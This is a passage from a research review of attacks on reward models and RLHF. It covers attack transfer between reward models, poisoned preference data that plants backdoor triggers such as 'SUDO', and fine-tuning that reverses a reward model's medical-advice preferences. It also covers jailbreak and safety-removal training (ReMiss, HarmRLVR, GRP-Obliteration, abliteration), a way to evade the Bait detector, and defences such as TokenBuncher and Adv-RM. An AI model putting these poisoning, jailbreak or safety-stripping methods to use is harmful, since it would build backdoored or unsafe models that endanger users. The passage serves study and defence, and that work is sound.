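Bukharin and colleagues used Adv-RM to train an attacker to write answers that would fool one reward model, then tested whether the same answers fooled the others. They report "some weak transfer" for attacks on the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. The attacks also exposed a different weakness in each target.

That is evidence against easy transfer, but the method discourages transfer. When the target was Skywork or the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, answers also had to score badly on a second reward model, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron. The attacker was therefore penalized for any answer that scored highly on both models, so the lack of transfer to the 70-billion-parameter model is partly due to this design. Someone who wanted attacks to transfer would instead reward answers that score highly on several models at once.

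TOMPA doesn't have this problem, since it uses only the target's own scores. But Zhang and colleagues did not report how the gibberish they found for one Skywork model scored on the other. The examples for both models mix programming terms with fragments of several languages, though the exact fragments differ. Scoring each model's strings on the other would be an easy way to test whether they transfer.

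Some attacks don't even transfer to new questions on the same model. Tiwari and colleagues found token strings that earned high scores from Qwen's process reward model on the solutions used in the search. The strings didn't work on new questions, even though those high scores were fairly stable when the researchers varied the strings slightly.

Readable text seems to transfer better, at least between language-model judges. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to write preambles, which steer a chatbot towards answers that a judge will score highly. The model was trained using only one judge, Command R+, but all three judges in the transfer test gave the resulting answers their highest scores. Human evaluators flagged these answers as manipulated almost as rarely as ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues' stock phrases also fooled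 judges from several developers.

However, several judges may give high scores because the preambles improved the answers, not because the judges share an error. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because if an answer's true quality is h points higher and every judge's error is h points lower, all the scores stay the same. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or a problem with a known solution. The stock phrases are a clearer case of shared error, because "Solution" is never a correct answer.

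### Private reward models remain almost untested

There is no known published test of whether answers that fool a public reward model also fool the reward models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Outsiders can't submit answers to those models and read the scores. GPT-4o and Claude were tested as chatbots prompted to judge answers, which are different systems from the reward models used to train them. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that strings optimized on open-weight chatbots could also get past the safeguards of closed ones, but this result concerns chatbots rather than reward models.

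An experiment in Adv-RM comes closest to testing whether a public model's flaws spread to other systems. Bukharin and colleagues attacked the public 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, using an unreleased NVIDIA reward model as a second scorer. The attacker found answers that the public model scored high and the private one scored low, so the two clearly didn't share every flaw. But the attacker was rewarded for finding such disagreements, so the experiment doesn't show how many flaws they did share.

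An attacker also needs a way to have the private reward model score the answer. In RLHF, a lab's reward model scores answers from the lab's own policy, which is very unlikely to write TOMPA's gibberish. The risk is greater if a lab uses its reward model to filter text from outside, because an attacker could plant high-scoring text where the lab collects data.

### Poisoned preferences in a reward model

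Tampering is a more direct route, because the attacker chooses the flaw. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a dishonest annotator who wants a chatbot to obey harmful requests whenever a secret word appears. They took Anthropic's public data on harmless answers, added "SUDO" to the end of some prompts, and swapped the labels so that the more harmful answer counted as better. They then trained reward models from Llama 2. The results for the 7-billion-parameter version were:

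| Share of pairs poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% (4,253 pairs) | 74.1% | 27.2% |

When 5% of its training data was poisoned, the reward model scored the more harmful answer higher in 72% of pairs with the trigger present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall, so a standard test would have missed the backdoor. Six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, also worked.

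The backdoor was harder to get into the policy than into the reward model. After one pass of PPO, the policy obeyed harmful requests containing the trigger only if at least 5% of the preference data was poisoned, ten times the amount that broke the reward model. At 3%, the attack worked if PPO ran for two passes, though less strongly. It also worked at 3% if all the poisoned prompts concerned murder, but the effect was then mostly limited to that topic. Policies with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters were about equally vulnerable.

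These results assume that the developer reuses the poisoned prompts for PPO, so the policy sees the trigger during training and is rewarded for harmful answers to it. Someone who downloads a poisoned reward model will usually train on other prompts. If "SUDO" never appears in them, the policy cannot learn to associate it with harmful answers. The 5% figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a downloaded reward model, and that risk may be much lower if the trigger is rare.

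An attacker could choose a common phrase instead. "Can you", the trigger in the AI-keyword experiment, appears in 4% to 20% of the prompts in four public datasets. It would come up often in policy training, but also when anyone tested the reward model on ordinary prompts. The trigger could also be in the answer. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) describes reward models that score normal answers correctly but give higher scores to any answer containing a trigger word or sentence. A policy trained with such a reward model could produce the trigger by chance and learn to write it everywhere, which would be easy to notice.

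Preference data can bias a reward model even when its labels are correct. Hahm and colleagues took ordinary preference data and added pairs in which only the better answer mentioned AI. When these pairs made up 5% of the total, best-of-n sampling with the resulting reward model amplified the bias toward mentioning AI about as much as it did with a model trained on the fully tampered data. Checking whether the better answer was labeled as preferred would reveal nothing wrong with those pairs.

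### A thousand pairs of bad medical advice

An attacker who starts from a trained reward model needs very little data. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned two top-ranked Skywork models on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions, with the harmful answer labeled as better. One question was about a two-year-old who had just had a first seizure. The sound answer told the parent to have the child seen that day, while the harmful one said there was usually no need to rush to hospital.

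The researchers then tested the models on 799 new pairs that a different language model had written, covering eight areas of advice. The original Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer. After the medical training, it did so in 99% of medical pairs and in an average of 86% across the other seven areas, from 55% for relationships to 100% for home safety. When the model was trained on financial advice instead, it preferred the harmful answer in an average of 97% of pairs across the areas it hadn't been trained on. The spread from narrow harmful training to unrelated subjects is called emergent misalignment, and researchers had previously studied it in chatbots.

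As a control, the researchers trained the same model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was marked as better. The resulting model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs, so most of the effect came from the harmful content.

The geometry of the model helps to explain how so little data could reverse its preferences. The score is

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos α,

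where h is the list of numbers that represents the answer at its last token, w is the list of weights in the final layer, and α is the angle between them. A smaller angle gives a higher score. In the original model, the average angle was 77.9° for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones. Training on politeness reduced this gap from 14.9° to 1.2° without reversing it. Harmful training squeezed the two groups together in the same way, but also moved the harmful answers 1.1° to 1.4° closer to w than the sound ones, which reversed the ranking. The squeeze came first: after 10 of the 63 training steps, most of the gap had gone, but the model still preferred sound answers. Puri and Prakash don't show that the squeeze is necessary for the reversal.

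The medically trained model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8% to 78.5%, still above the 76.1% listed for Ai2's 70-billion-parameter model in the published ranking. Its safety score fell from 96.3% to 85.3%. An attacker could publish such a model as a slightly weaker variant of the original, and its benchmark results would look respectable.

The model still did well on the benchmark's safety questions, however, and it preferred the harmful answer in only 17% of pairs of answers to broad, open-ended questions. The study also covers just two reward models from one developer, and Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on either. They describe the supply-chain risk as "inferred rather than demonstrated".

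### What can a downloader check?

The first step is to check that the file is the one the developer released. Verifying its cryptographic signature or checksum would expose an altered copy. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face now offers model signing and automated scanning, but that few people use signing and sites share no common standard. The SafeTensors file format prevents a model file from running hidden code when loaded, but it doesn't affect how the model scores answers. A valid signature also doesn't help if the developer trained the model on poisoned data.

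A downloader can also write pairs of sound and harmful advice on several subjects and see which answers score higher. This would easily expose the medically trained model. Even on relationships, where it least often scored harmful advice above sound advice, its chance of ranking all 20 pairs correctly is about one in nine million, if the pairs are independent. But the test would reveal a backdoor only if the prompts happened to contain the trigger, and a bias towards one brand only if someone thought to test for it.

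Anyone who has the original model can compare its scores with those of the modified version. In Puri and Prakash's test, the average gap between sound and harmful answers fell from 37 points to about 3 after fine-tuning, whether the training data was harmful or polite. A much smaller gap is therefore a sign of narrow fine-tuning, but it doesn't show bad intent.

Secret triggers, or backdoors, are the hardest flaws to find. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor-finding competition in which the best entrants compared several sibling models, which a downloader rarely has. Publishing the preference data would let others search it for odd repeated strings and suspicious labels, but Skywork, for one, has kept its data private.

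The trained policy needs testing too, because a sound reward model can still amplify a bias that was there from the start. Hahm and colleagues propose sampling many answers to each prompt and checking whether they fall into two distinct groups with different scores. In their test, "can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the prompts this method flagged, so the method could help identify a trigger. But more than half of the flagged prompts didn't contain the phrase, and the method missed 44% of all the prompts that did.

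## Can a public reward model help someone find or build a harmful language model?

A public reward model can help with both. If it gives harmful answers low scores, someone can use it to search for prompts that make a chatbot give low-scoring answers, or train the chatbot on the reversed score to make it harmful in general. But an ordinary language model can supply a similar signal, and some attacks need no reward at all, so public reward models probably add little to this risk.

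### A contest to find hidden triggers

In their 2024 backdoor-finding competition, Rando and colleagues gave teams five chatbots built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each chatbot normally refused harmful requests, but the organizers had poisoned its preference data so that it obeyed them when the prompt ended with a secret string. For each chatbot, teams had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the chatbot's answers as harmful as possible.

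The organizers also supplied a reward model to measure the harm. They had trained it on the same preference data without the poison, so it scored safe answers high and harmful ones low. A team's result was the sum of the average scores for its five strings, and the lowest total won.

| String added to the prompts | Total score | Share of the planted strings' effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | +12.0 | 0% |
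| Third-placed team, Cod | −20.4 | 65% |
| Second-placed entrant, Krystof Mitka | −29.7 | 84% |
| Winning team, TML | −33.4 | 91% |
| The planted strings | −37.7 | 100% |

Mitka recovered one planted string exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. On one chatbot, TML's string drew more harmful responses than the planted one, with an average score of −7.1 compared with −5.2, although the two strings shared no tokens. But the task was hard, and five of the twelve teams finished with totals above zero.

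The reward model was only part of the winning method. TML changed one token at a time and kept each change that lowered the score. The 32,001 tokens can form about 3 × 10²² five-token strings, far too many for this kind of search, so TML compared the five chatbots' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. Tokens from a planted string appear unusually often in the poisoned training data, so their embeddings should have changed more than those of other tokens. For four of the chatbots, this left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens, which can form fewer than a billion five-token strings.

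Mitka narrowed the search in the same way, then ranked combinations of tokens without running the reward model on each one. Cod mostly searched for strings that made known harmful answers more likely, which was faster than scoring new answers and let the team use gradients. The reward model was useful for checking candidates, but it didn't guide the teams' searches. It was also specialized for harmlessness, and a general-purpose reward model might have measured harm less well.

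### ReMiss computes a reward from two language models

A search for harmful prompts doesn't need a separate reward model. The formula for the ideal policy that Rafailov and colleagues used to build DPO also works in reverse, so any fine-tuned language model implies a reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, this implied reward is

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the fine-tuned model and π₀ is the model before fine-tuning. An answer has a high implied reward if fine-tuning made it more likely.

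Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, used this implied reward to look for failures of safety training. For each prompt, they subtracted the implied reward of a harmful answer from that of a harmless one. Suppose the harmless answer is a refusal, and safety training made it 10 times as likely and the harmful answer one-hundredth as likely. With β set to 1, the gap is log 10 + log 100 = 6.9, so the implied reward correctly ranks the refusal higher. Now suppose that, with some string added to the prompt, the safety-trained model is half as likely as the original model to refuse and twice as likely to give the harmful answer. The gap falls to −1.4, so the harmful answer ranks higher and the chatbot may well comply.

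Xie and colleagues tested this measure on five chatbots with planted triggers. The gap was negative for about 20% of prompts without a trigger, about 40% with another chatbot's trigger and nearly 99% with the right one. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers got the harmful answers by sampling each chatbot with its trigger in place. The trigger was therefore almost bound to make those answers more likely. The test shows that the measure responds to a known trigger, but it doesn't show that someone could use the measure to find an unknown one.

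Their attack system, ReMiss, trains a language model to write readable additions to a prompt that make the gap as low as possible. By the researchers' automatic checks, it got harmful answers to 94% to 100% of new requests within ten tries on three chatbots with fairly weak safety training. On Llama 2 7B Chat, which had much stronger safety training, it succeeded for only 10.6%, though the three rival methods did worse. Withholding reward models would not affect ReMiss, because it relies instead on the probabilities that the target assigns to answers and a second language model to compare them with.

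### A sign error at OpenAI

The best-known case of a reward model training a policy to behave badly was an accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a code change at OpenAI that reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were training a model to continue texts in a positive tone. They had told their labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

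They write that a reversed reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug had also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. This makes sense if the first reversal applied to the whole RLHF objective, the reward minus the KL penalty. Reversing all of it gives

−r + β · log(π/π₀),

which rewards the policy for writing text that the original model would almost never write. The result would be gibberish. The second reversal changed the sign of the KL term back, giving

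−r − β · log(π/π₀).

This objective favours the worst-rated text that still reads like natural language.

The labelers were apparently still rating new text during the run, since the researchers suggest that any labeler should have been able to stop it. If so, their ratings would have kept the reward model accurate on the policy's new output, an advantage a downloaded reward model lacks.

### Why does a reversed quality score usually give junk?

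Most answers that a general-purpose reward model scores low are useless rather than dangerous. For example, random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers on the Skywork model that TOMPA attacked. An attacker who simply minimizes the score is therefore much more likely to find nonsense than usable harmful advice.

A KL penalty changes this. Suppose that a chatbot receives a harmful request, to which it has three possible answers:

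| Answer | Original probability | Score | Weight after reversing the score (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99% | 5 | 0.99 · e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007 |
| Harmful help | 1% | −5 | 0.01 · e⁵ ≈ 1.5 |
| Gibberish | e⁻⁵⁰⁰ | −10 | e⁻⁵⁰⁰ · e¹⁰ ≈ 0 |

With these invented numbers, the ideal policy gives harmful help 99.6% of the time once the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Without the penalty, only the score would matter, so the gibberish would be the best answer.

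Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emulated Disalignment* that minimizing a preference reward leads to harmful answers only when the request is harmful. If someone asks for help with a recipe, the low-scoring answers a chatbot might plausibly write are mostly wrong, vague or rude. Reversing a general quality score would therefore tend to make the chatbot worse at everything, including whatever the attacker wanted it for.

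A score that measures only safety is more useful to an attacker. On harmful requests, the score depends mainly on whether the chatbot complied, and the attacker can leave ordinary requests out of the training. Compliance is also easy to learn, because the chatbot can already answer questions and only has to stop refusing some of them.

### What harmful training achieved

The clearest measurements come from *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used harmful reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, which rewards a chatbot for complying with harmful requests. A small classifier set the reward by rating how harmful each answer was. For comparison, they also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the chatbot to imitate prewritten harmful answers. They ran it at three strengths, with about the same computing budget.

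The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A separate classifier judged whether the answers to StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, were unsafe. The last column covers questions that need specialist knowledge and have an openly malicious purpose.

| Training | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | School maths | Competition maths | Malicious specialist questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
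| None | 5.75% | 89.4% | 70.4% | 15.0% |
| Supervised, weakest | 30.0% | 87.6% | 70.8% | 30.4% |
| Supervised, medium | 65.5% | 33.2% | 61.0% | 52.1% |
| Supervised, strongest | 68.1% | 49.4% | 52.6% | 11.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 89.2% | 72.4% | 65.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the chatbot give harmful answers at a high rate only when it was strong enough to damage the chatbot's mathematical ability. Reinforcement learning produced more harmful answers without damaging that ability.

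Reinforcement learning had a smaller advantage in some other tests. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it raised the rate to 45.0%, compared with 44.0% for the strongest supervised run, though a language-model judge rated its answers as more harmful. With Mistral's Ministral-8B, even the weakest supervised run reached 69.0% on StrongREJECT, compared with 83.7% for reinforcement learning, and did so without hurting performance on school maths.

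Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HarmRLVR*, found a similar pattern across five open-weight models. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o-mini gave the answer the highest of five harmfulness ratings. Reinforcement learning succeeded 96.0% of the time on average. On Llama 3 8B, it succeeded 96.9% of the time, compared with 84.3% for supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning also cut that model's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 78.3% to 66.1%, but it barely lowered the accuracy of two Qwen models, so the loss of accuracy depends on the model and the training.

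Reinforcement learning probably does less damage because the chatbot learns from its own answers, while supervised fine-tuning makes it copy another writer's style as well as the harmful content. On harmful requests, Liu and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the original model of 0.18 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.03 after reinforcement learning. An attacker using reinforcement learning also doesn't need any harmful answers to train on, only a set of requests and something to score the replies.

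The jump from 15.0% to 65.3% on specialist questions came mostly from the training giving access to knowledge the chatbot already had. A classifier that rates harmfulness can't teach a chatbot chemistry, and the chatbot had probably refused many of these questions before.

Overoptimization can also weaken an attack. When Liu and colleagues tried DPO, the chatbot learned to repeat the harmful request instead of answering it, and the attack succeeded only 42.4% of the time. An attacker therefore needs a reward that distinguishes real help with a harmful request from text that merely looks harmful.

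### Does the reward have to come from a reward model?

None of these experiments used a general-purpose public reward model such as Skywork's or NVIDIA's. Feng and colleagues took their classifier from earlier research on harmful fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B, an ordinary open-weight language model, to rate the answers. Replacing it with DeepSeek-R1 made little difference, lowering the success rate on Llama 3 from 96.9% to 93.7%.

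*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, used GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 rated each answer on how harmful it was and how directly and specifically it dealt with the request, so empty or irrelevant answers earned less reward. The researchers attacked 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They measured success by multiplying the share of harmful requests a model answered by the share of its ordinary abilities it kept. The average score was 81%, and it was still 79% when they trained each model on just one harmful request.

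They compared this with abliteration, which uses no reward or reinforcement learning. Abliteration finds a direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing, then edits the weights to remove it. It averaged 69% on the same measure. The gap varied widely between tests. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, training on a single request led to harmful answers to 46% of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 18% for abliteration, but abliteration did slightly better on three of the other four safety benchmarks.

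Zhou and colleagues' method, Emulated Disalignment, gets its reward from a pair of published models, one from before safety training and one from after. As in ReMiss, the ratio of the models' probabilities gives an implied reward, which here favours safe answers, and the method reverses it. The ideal policy for the reversed reward can be calculated from the two models' probabilities, so an attacker can sample from an approximation of it, one token at a time, without any training.

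Across four pairs of models from 2023, this method produced harmful answers 27% to 58% of the time. When instructed to be malicious, the models from before safety training already did so 15% to 27% of the time. Zhou and colleagues say that their method doubles the harm, but by these averages it did so for only one pair. For the others, the increase was 64% to 76%. Relying more heavily on the reversed reward made the answers more harmful at first and then less harmful, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments on overoptimization.

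### How much risk does a public reward model add?

The best way to estimate the risk a public reward model adds is to ask what an attacker could do without it. In Russinovich and colleagues' comparison, reinforcement learning with a judge beat abliteration by 12 points on average, which was roughly the benefit of having a reward signal of any kind. Anyone can set up such a judge with a prompt, so a public reward model would add risk only to the extent that it worked better than the judge.

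A public reward model probably gives an attacker very little advantage over a prompted judge. Attacks guided by two quite different judges had success rates only 3 points apart on Llama 3, and a general-purpose reward model may be a worse guide than either because it gives low scores to incompetent responses as well as harmful ones. This estimate is indirect, since none of these studies ran the same attack with both a public reward model and a prompted judge.

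A specialist scorer could still save an attacker time and money. Feng and colleagues assume that attackers would choose a small classifier because it is fast and cheap to run. A specialist scorer offers less of an advantage in privacy. The provider of a commercial judge could notice thousands of requests to rate harmful text, but an attacker can avoid this by running an open-weight language model as the judge.

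Many attackers wouldn't need to train anything, because they can download a chatbot that doesn't refuse. For their comparison with abliteration, Russinovich and colleagues downloaded models whose refusals other people had already removed. Liu and colleagues used a published "uncensored" model to write the harmful answers for supervised fine-tuning.

Attackers can't easily find a substitute for a capable language model whose weights they can change. The policies trained in these studies had at most 20 billion parameters, and benchmarks of harmful requests measure a model's compliance more than its ability to cause serious damage. If a developer published a powerful policy but withheld its reward model, most of the risk would remain.

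The evidence that public reward models add little to misuse comes from general harmfulness scores, so it doesn't cover a reward model that accurately judges technical work in a dangerous field. Training with such a model might give a policy skills it didn't have, instead of just removing its refusals. A prompted judge with no expertise in the field couldn't do the same.

### TokenBuncher removes the variety that training needs

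Because attackers can easily replace the reward, defences have to protect the policy. Feng and colleagues designed one such defence, TokenBuncher, for developers to apply before they publish a model's weights.

Reinforcement learning works by comparing different answers. If a chatbot writes four answers to a harmful request and one partly complies, the attacker's reward makes answers like that one more likely. If all four are the same refusal, they earn the same reward and training doesn't change the chatbot. Feng and colleagues prove more generally that the size of the training signal is at most a constant times √H, where H is the chatbot's average entropy, a measure of how much its choice of tokens varies.

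The TokenBuncher paper first tried minimizing entropy directly on a set of harmful requests. This reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers after an attack from 78.6% to 42.5%, but the chatbot's answers to unfamiliar requests still varied too much. TokenBuncher instead uses reinforcement learning to reward low entropy, which covers a wider range of the chatbot's possible answers. It also adds random noise to the probabilities of tokens the chatbot would rarely choose in reply to a harmful request. If an attacker shifts probability towards those tokens, the noise grows and the answers turn into nonsense.

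Feng and colleagues used four reinforcement-learning algorithms to attack three models protected by TokenBuncher. The rate of harmful answers never exceeded 2% on either benchmark. With four earlier defences, designed against supervised fine-tuning, the rate was between 46% and 86% on StrongREJECT. TokenBuncher had little effect on the models' ordinary abilities, and the researchers could still fine-tune the protected models for harmless tasks.

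The protection was weaker against requests very different from those used to build the defence, such as requests hidden in role-play, and the harmful rate rose to about 14%. Adding some of these requests to the defence's training data brought it back to almost zero, but a developer can't do that to copies that people have already downloaded. Feng and colleagues warn that their method isn't a complete defence, and say that an attacker can still get harmful answers by using supervised fine-tuning, though this makes the chatbot less capable.

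### Bait tests a customer's reward function

Some companies sell reinforcement learning as a service. The customer supplies the tasks and a reward function, and the company trains the model on its own computers. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) misused one such service, Tinker, to attack gpt-oss-20b. The attack raised the model's average harmfulness score across three benchmarks, as rated by a language-model judge, from about 2% to 67%. The researchers estimate that such an attack can cost as little as $20.

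Their defence tests the reward function during training. The company keeps a harmful model of its own and secretly mixes some of its answers, the bait, with those from the customer's model. It then calculates

δ = average reward for the bait − average reward for the other answers.

Suppose the bait earns an average of 8 points and the other answers earn 1. Then δ is 7, which suggests that the customer is rewarding harm, so the company reverses the rewards for that group before training on them. If the task is instead to buy the right product in an online shop, harmful text should earn nothing and successful answers should earn something, so δ is negative and the company leaves the rewards unchanged.

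The method often flags harmless tasks early in training, when the customer's model fails every attempt, and its false-positive rate started at about 75%. This does little damage because the bait and the other answers all receive zero reward, and reversing identical rewards changes nothing.

Huang and colleagues tested Bait on small models in their own copy of such a service, mixing harmful requests into three harmless tasks.

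| Harmless task | Harmfulness without Bait | Harmfulness with Bait | Task accuracy without Bait | Task accuracy with Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles | 28.6% | 6.8% | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| Household tasks | 59.4% | 14.5% | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Online shopping | 61.1% | 22.0% | 62.0% | 61.1% |

For number puzzles, harmfulness stayed about the same as before training. The other two results varied considerably between runs, and the averages show that some harmful learning still occurred. Bait increased computing time by about 4% and memory use by 47%.

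The researchers also tried an attack to evade Bait, in which the customer guesses that the highest-scoring answers are bait and reports a reward of zero for them. At most, this raised the share of harmful groups that Bait missed from about 5% to about 30%. However, it also withheld rewards from some of the most harmful answers by the customer's own model, so the model learned less from them. With six bait answers in each group of 24, harmfulness stayed at about 6%, but with only one it reached 13.7%. The researchers tested no other attack of this kind, and their analysis implies that a customer who recognized bait more reliably would evade detection more often.

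Bait would work equally well whether the attacker's reward came from a public reward model, a prompted judge or a function the attacker wrote. But it can only protect models that stay on the company's computers, because it can't stop people who download the weights from training the model on their own computers.

### Reversing the reward didn't repair the damage

Liu and colleagues tried to make the Llama 3 model they had attacked safe again by rewarding refusals instead of harmful answers to the same requests. The attack success rate fell only from 96.9% to 96.5%, while the chatbot's usefulness fell from 7.7 to 2.7 out of 10.

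The same training worked well on a DeepSeek model that had never received dedicated safety training. Its rate of fully harmful answers fell from 29.1% to 0.4%, and its usefulness fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-driven attacks cause a collapse that simply reversing the reward can't undo.

A lack of variety in the attacked chatbot's answers might be part of the reason. If each answer independently had a 96.9% chance of being fully harmful, all four answers in a group would be fully harmful 88% of the time, leaving few refusals to reward. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3's answers were equally one-sided before the attack, when only 1.8% were fully harmful, and training still changed its behaviour.

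The experiment covers one attacked model and one method of repair. Another method, SafeLoRA, restricts fine-tuning changes to directions that its designers consider safe. At its more effective setting, it reduced the attacked model's average harmfulness from 4.96 to 3.33 on a five-point scale, with only a small loss of usefulness. The repair was partial, and a company that still has the original weights can go back to them.

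## Can a reward model be made robust when attackers have a copy?

Developers can make a reward model harder to fool, but nobody has shown that one stays robust when attackers have its weights and keep searching for failures. Retraining on known failures can defeat the attack that produced them, and it slows some other attacks. Researchers have tested most other defences only on fixed examples or in ordinary training.

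### Attackers who know the defence

Earlier research on adversarial examples, much of it on image classifiers, gives reason for caution. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting adversarial inputs by optimizing against the specific signal each method measured. A later study examined nine defences from a single conference and broke seven. Those seven had made gradients useless to attackers without removing the underlying errors. Another study broke thirteen more defences.

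Researchers should test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and can adapt to it. Any attacker can do this with an open-weight reward model, because anyone can download the defended model, read how its developers trained it and search for new attacks.

### Adv-RM adds its own attacks to the training data

Bukharin and colleagues built new preference pairs from the bad answers that Adv-RM found, labeling each one as worse than an ordinary answer to the same prompt. They chose ordinary answers with above-average scores so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer poor ones. The attack succeeds so often that they didn't need people to check the labels.

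The researchers added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked that one too. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the adversarial answers were too similar to each other and the reward model overfitted to them.

Retraining also delayed reward hacking in ordinary RLHF. In tests with real preference data, judged by language models, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In a synthetic test with a gold reward model, the best policy was only slightly better than with a conventional reward model, and the main benefit was that quality fell less after its peak. A developer who already stops training at the right moment would therefore gain little.

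Adv-RM did little harm to ordinary accuracy. On the first RewardBench, accuracy on hard chat rose from 61.2% to 64.0%, while ordinary chat fell from 97.2% to 96.1% and safety from 85.4% to 85.1%. Conventional RLHF took 224 GPU-hours, of which the reward model needed only 32, and two rounds of Adv-RM tripled the total to 672.

Bukharin and colleagues retrained only their own 8-billion-parameter reward models, not the three public ones they had attacked. Adv-RM's search also can't find bad answers that fool both of the reward models it uses, so such answers could remain after the attack stops working.

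### Another team attacked retrained models with the weights

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) note in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their retrained models against standard attacks. Tamber and colleagues ran such tests on their own 3-billion-parameter reward models. Their most robust version combined four kinds of adversarial training, using spelling and word-order errors, gradient-guided token swaps, small shifts in the numbers that represent each token, and irrelevant sentences inserted into answers.

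They then took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good answer and three bad ones, where every model had scored the good answer above the bad ones. A search edited each bad answer until it outscored the good one, for up to 512 steps. Each step tested 256 candidates, so the search could use about 131,000 scores on a single answer.

| Attack | Needs the weights? | Success, ordinary model | Success, retrained model | Average steps, ordinary model | Average steps, retrained model |
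|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and word-order errors | No | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | Yes | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible word swaps | No | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |

The averages count each failed search as 512 steps. A second language model, trained to fill in missing words, proposed the plausible word swaps.

Tamber and colleagues warn against concluding that retraining failed, because they deliberately gave the attacker a very large budget and two of the attacks needed nearly three times as many steps after retraining. But an attacker with a private copy needs only more computing time to run the extra steps. Retraining also did little to stop the word swaps, which need only the reward model's scores.

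The success rates may be too high, because the criterion doesn't require the edited answer to remain worse than the good one. A word swap could correct a wrong date, for example. This problem affects both models, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either rate alone.

Training against one attack did not reliably protect against others. Training a reward model only on gradient-guided swaps reduced that attack's success rate to 68.3%, but the plausible word swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time. The combined training lowered average accuracy on two benchmarks only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%. It also helped slightly in RLHF with larger, 8-billion-parameter models. In one comparison, Gemini 3 Flash chose the answers of the policy trained with the more robust reward model 46.3% of the time and those of the other policy 42.6% of the time.

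### REFORM uses the reward model to find its own failures

Adv-RM needs a second reward model to identify answers that are probably bad. REFORM, which Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) describe in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, uses two policies instead. One is trained on normal preference data and writes mostly good answers, while the other is trained on the same data with the labels swapped and writes mostly bad ones.

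To find overrated bad answers, REFORM builds them one token at a time. The second policy proposes its most probable next tokens, and REFORM picks the token v with the highest value of

r(text so far + v) + α · log π(v),

where r is the reward model's score, π(v) is the probability that the policy gives the token, and α controls how much fluency counts. The result should be a readable bad answer with an undeservedly high score. REFORM also steers the first policy towards low scores, to find good answers that the reward model underrates. For this search the paper minimizes the same sum, which would favour improbable tokens if α is positive, so the plus sign should be a minus.

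Pathmanathan and Huang applied the method to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier research suggested that these have the most influence on the reward model. Each pair can yield two new ones, so Anthropic's preference dataset grew by 10%, from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs. The researchers then retrained the reward model from scratch. RRM, which adds answers from other prompts, used 340,296 pairs.

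To test the retrained reward model, the researchers had Llama 3 70B pad the test answers, or capitalize, repeat or misspell their harmful parts, and measured how much these changes reduced the model's accuracy. In the version published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report that robustness improved by an average of 35% to 45%, although the retrained model did slightly worse on capitalization.

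Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to 3 and 9 pairs and could be due to chance. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that REFORM makes a reward model robust in general, since no search could generate every possible failure.

### Ensembles help when their members disagree

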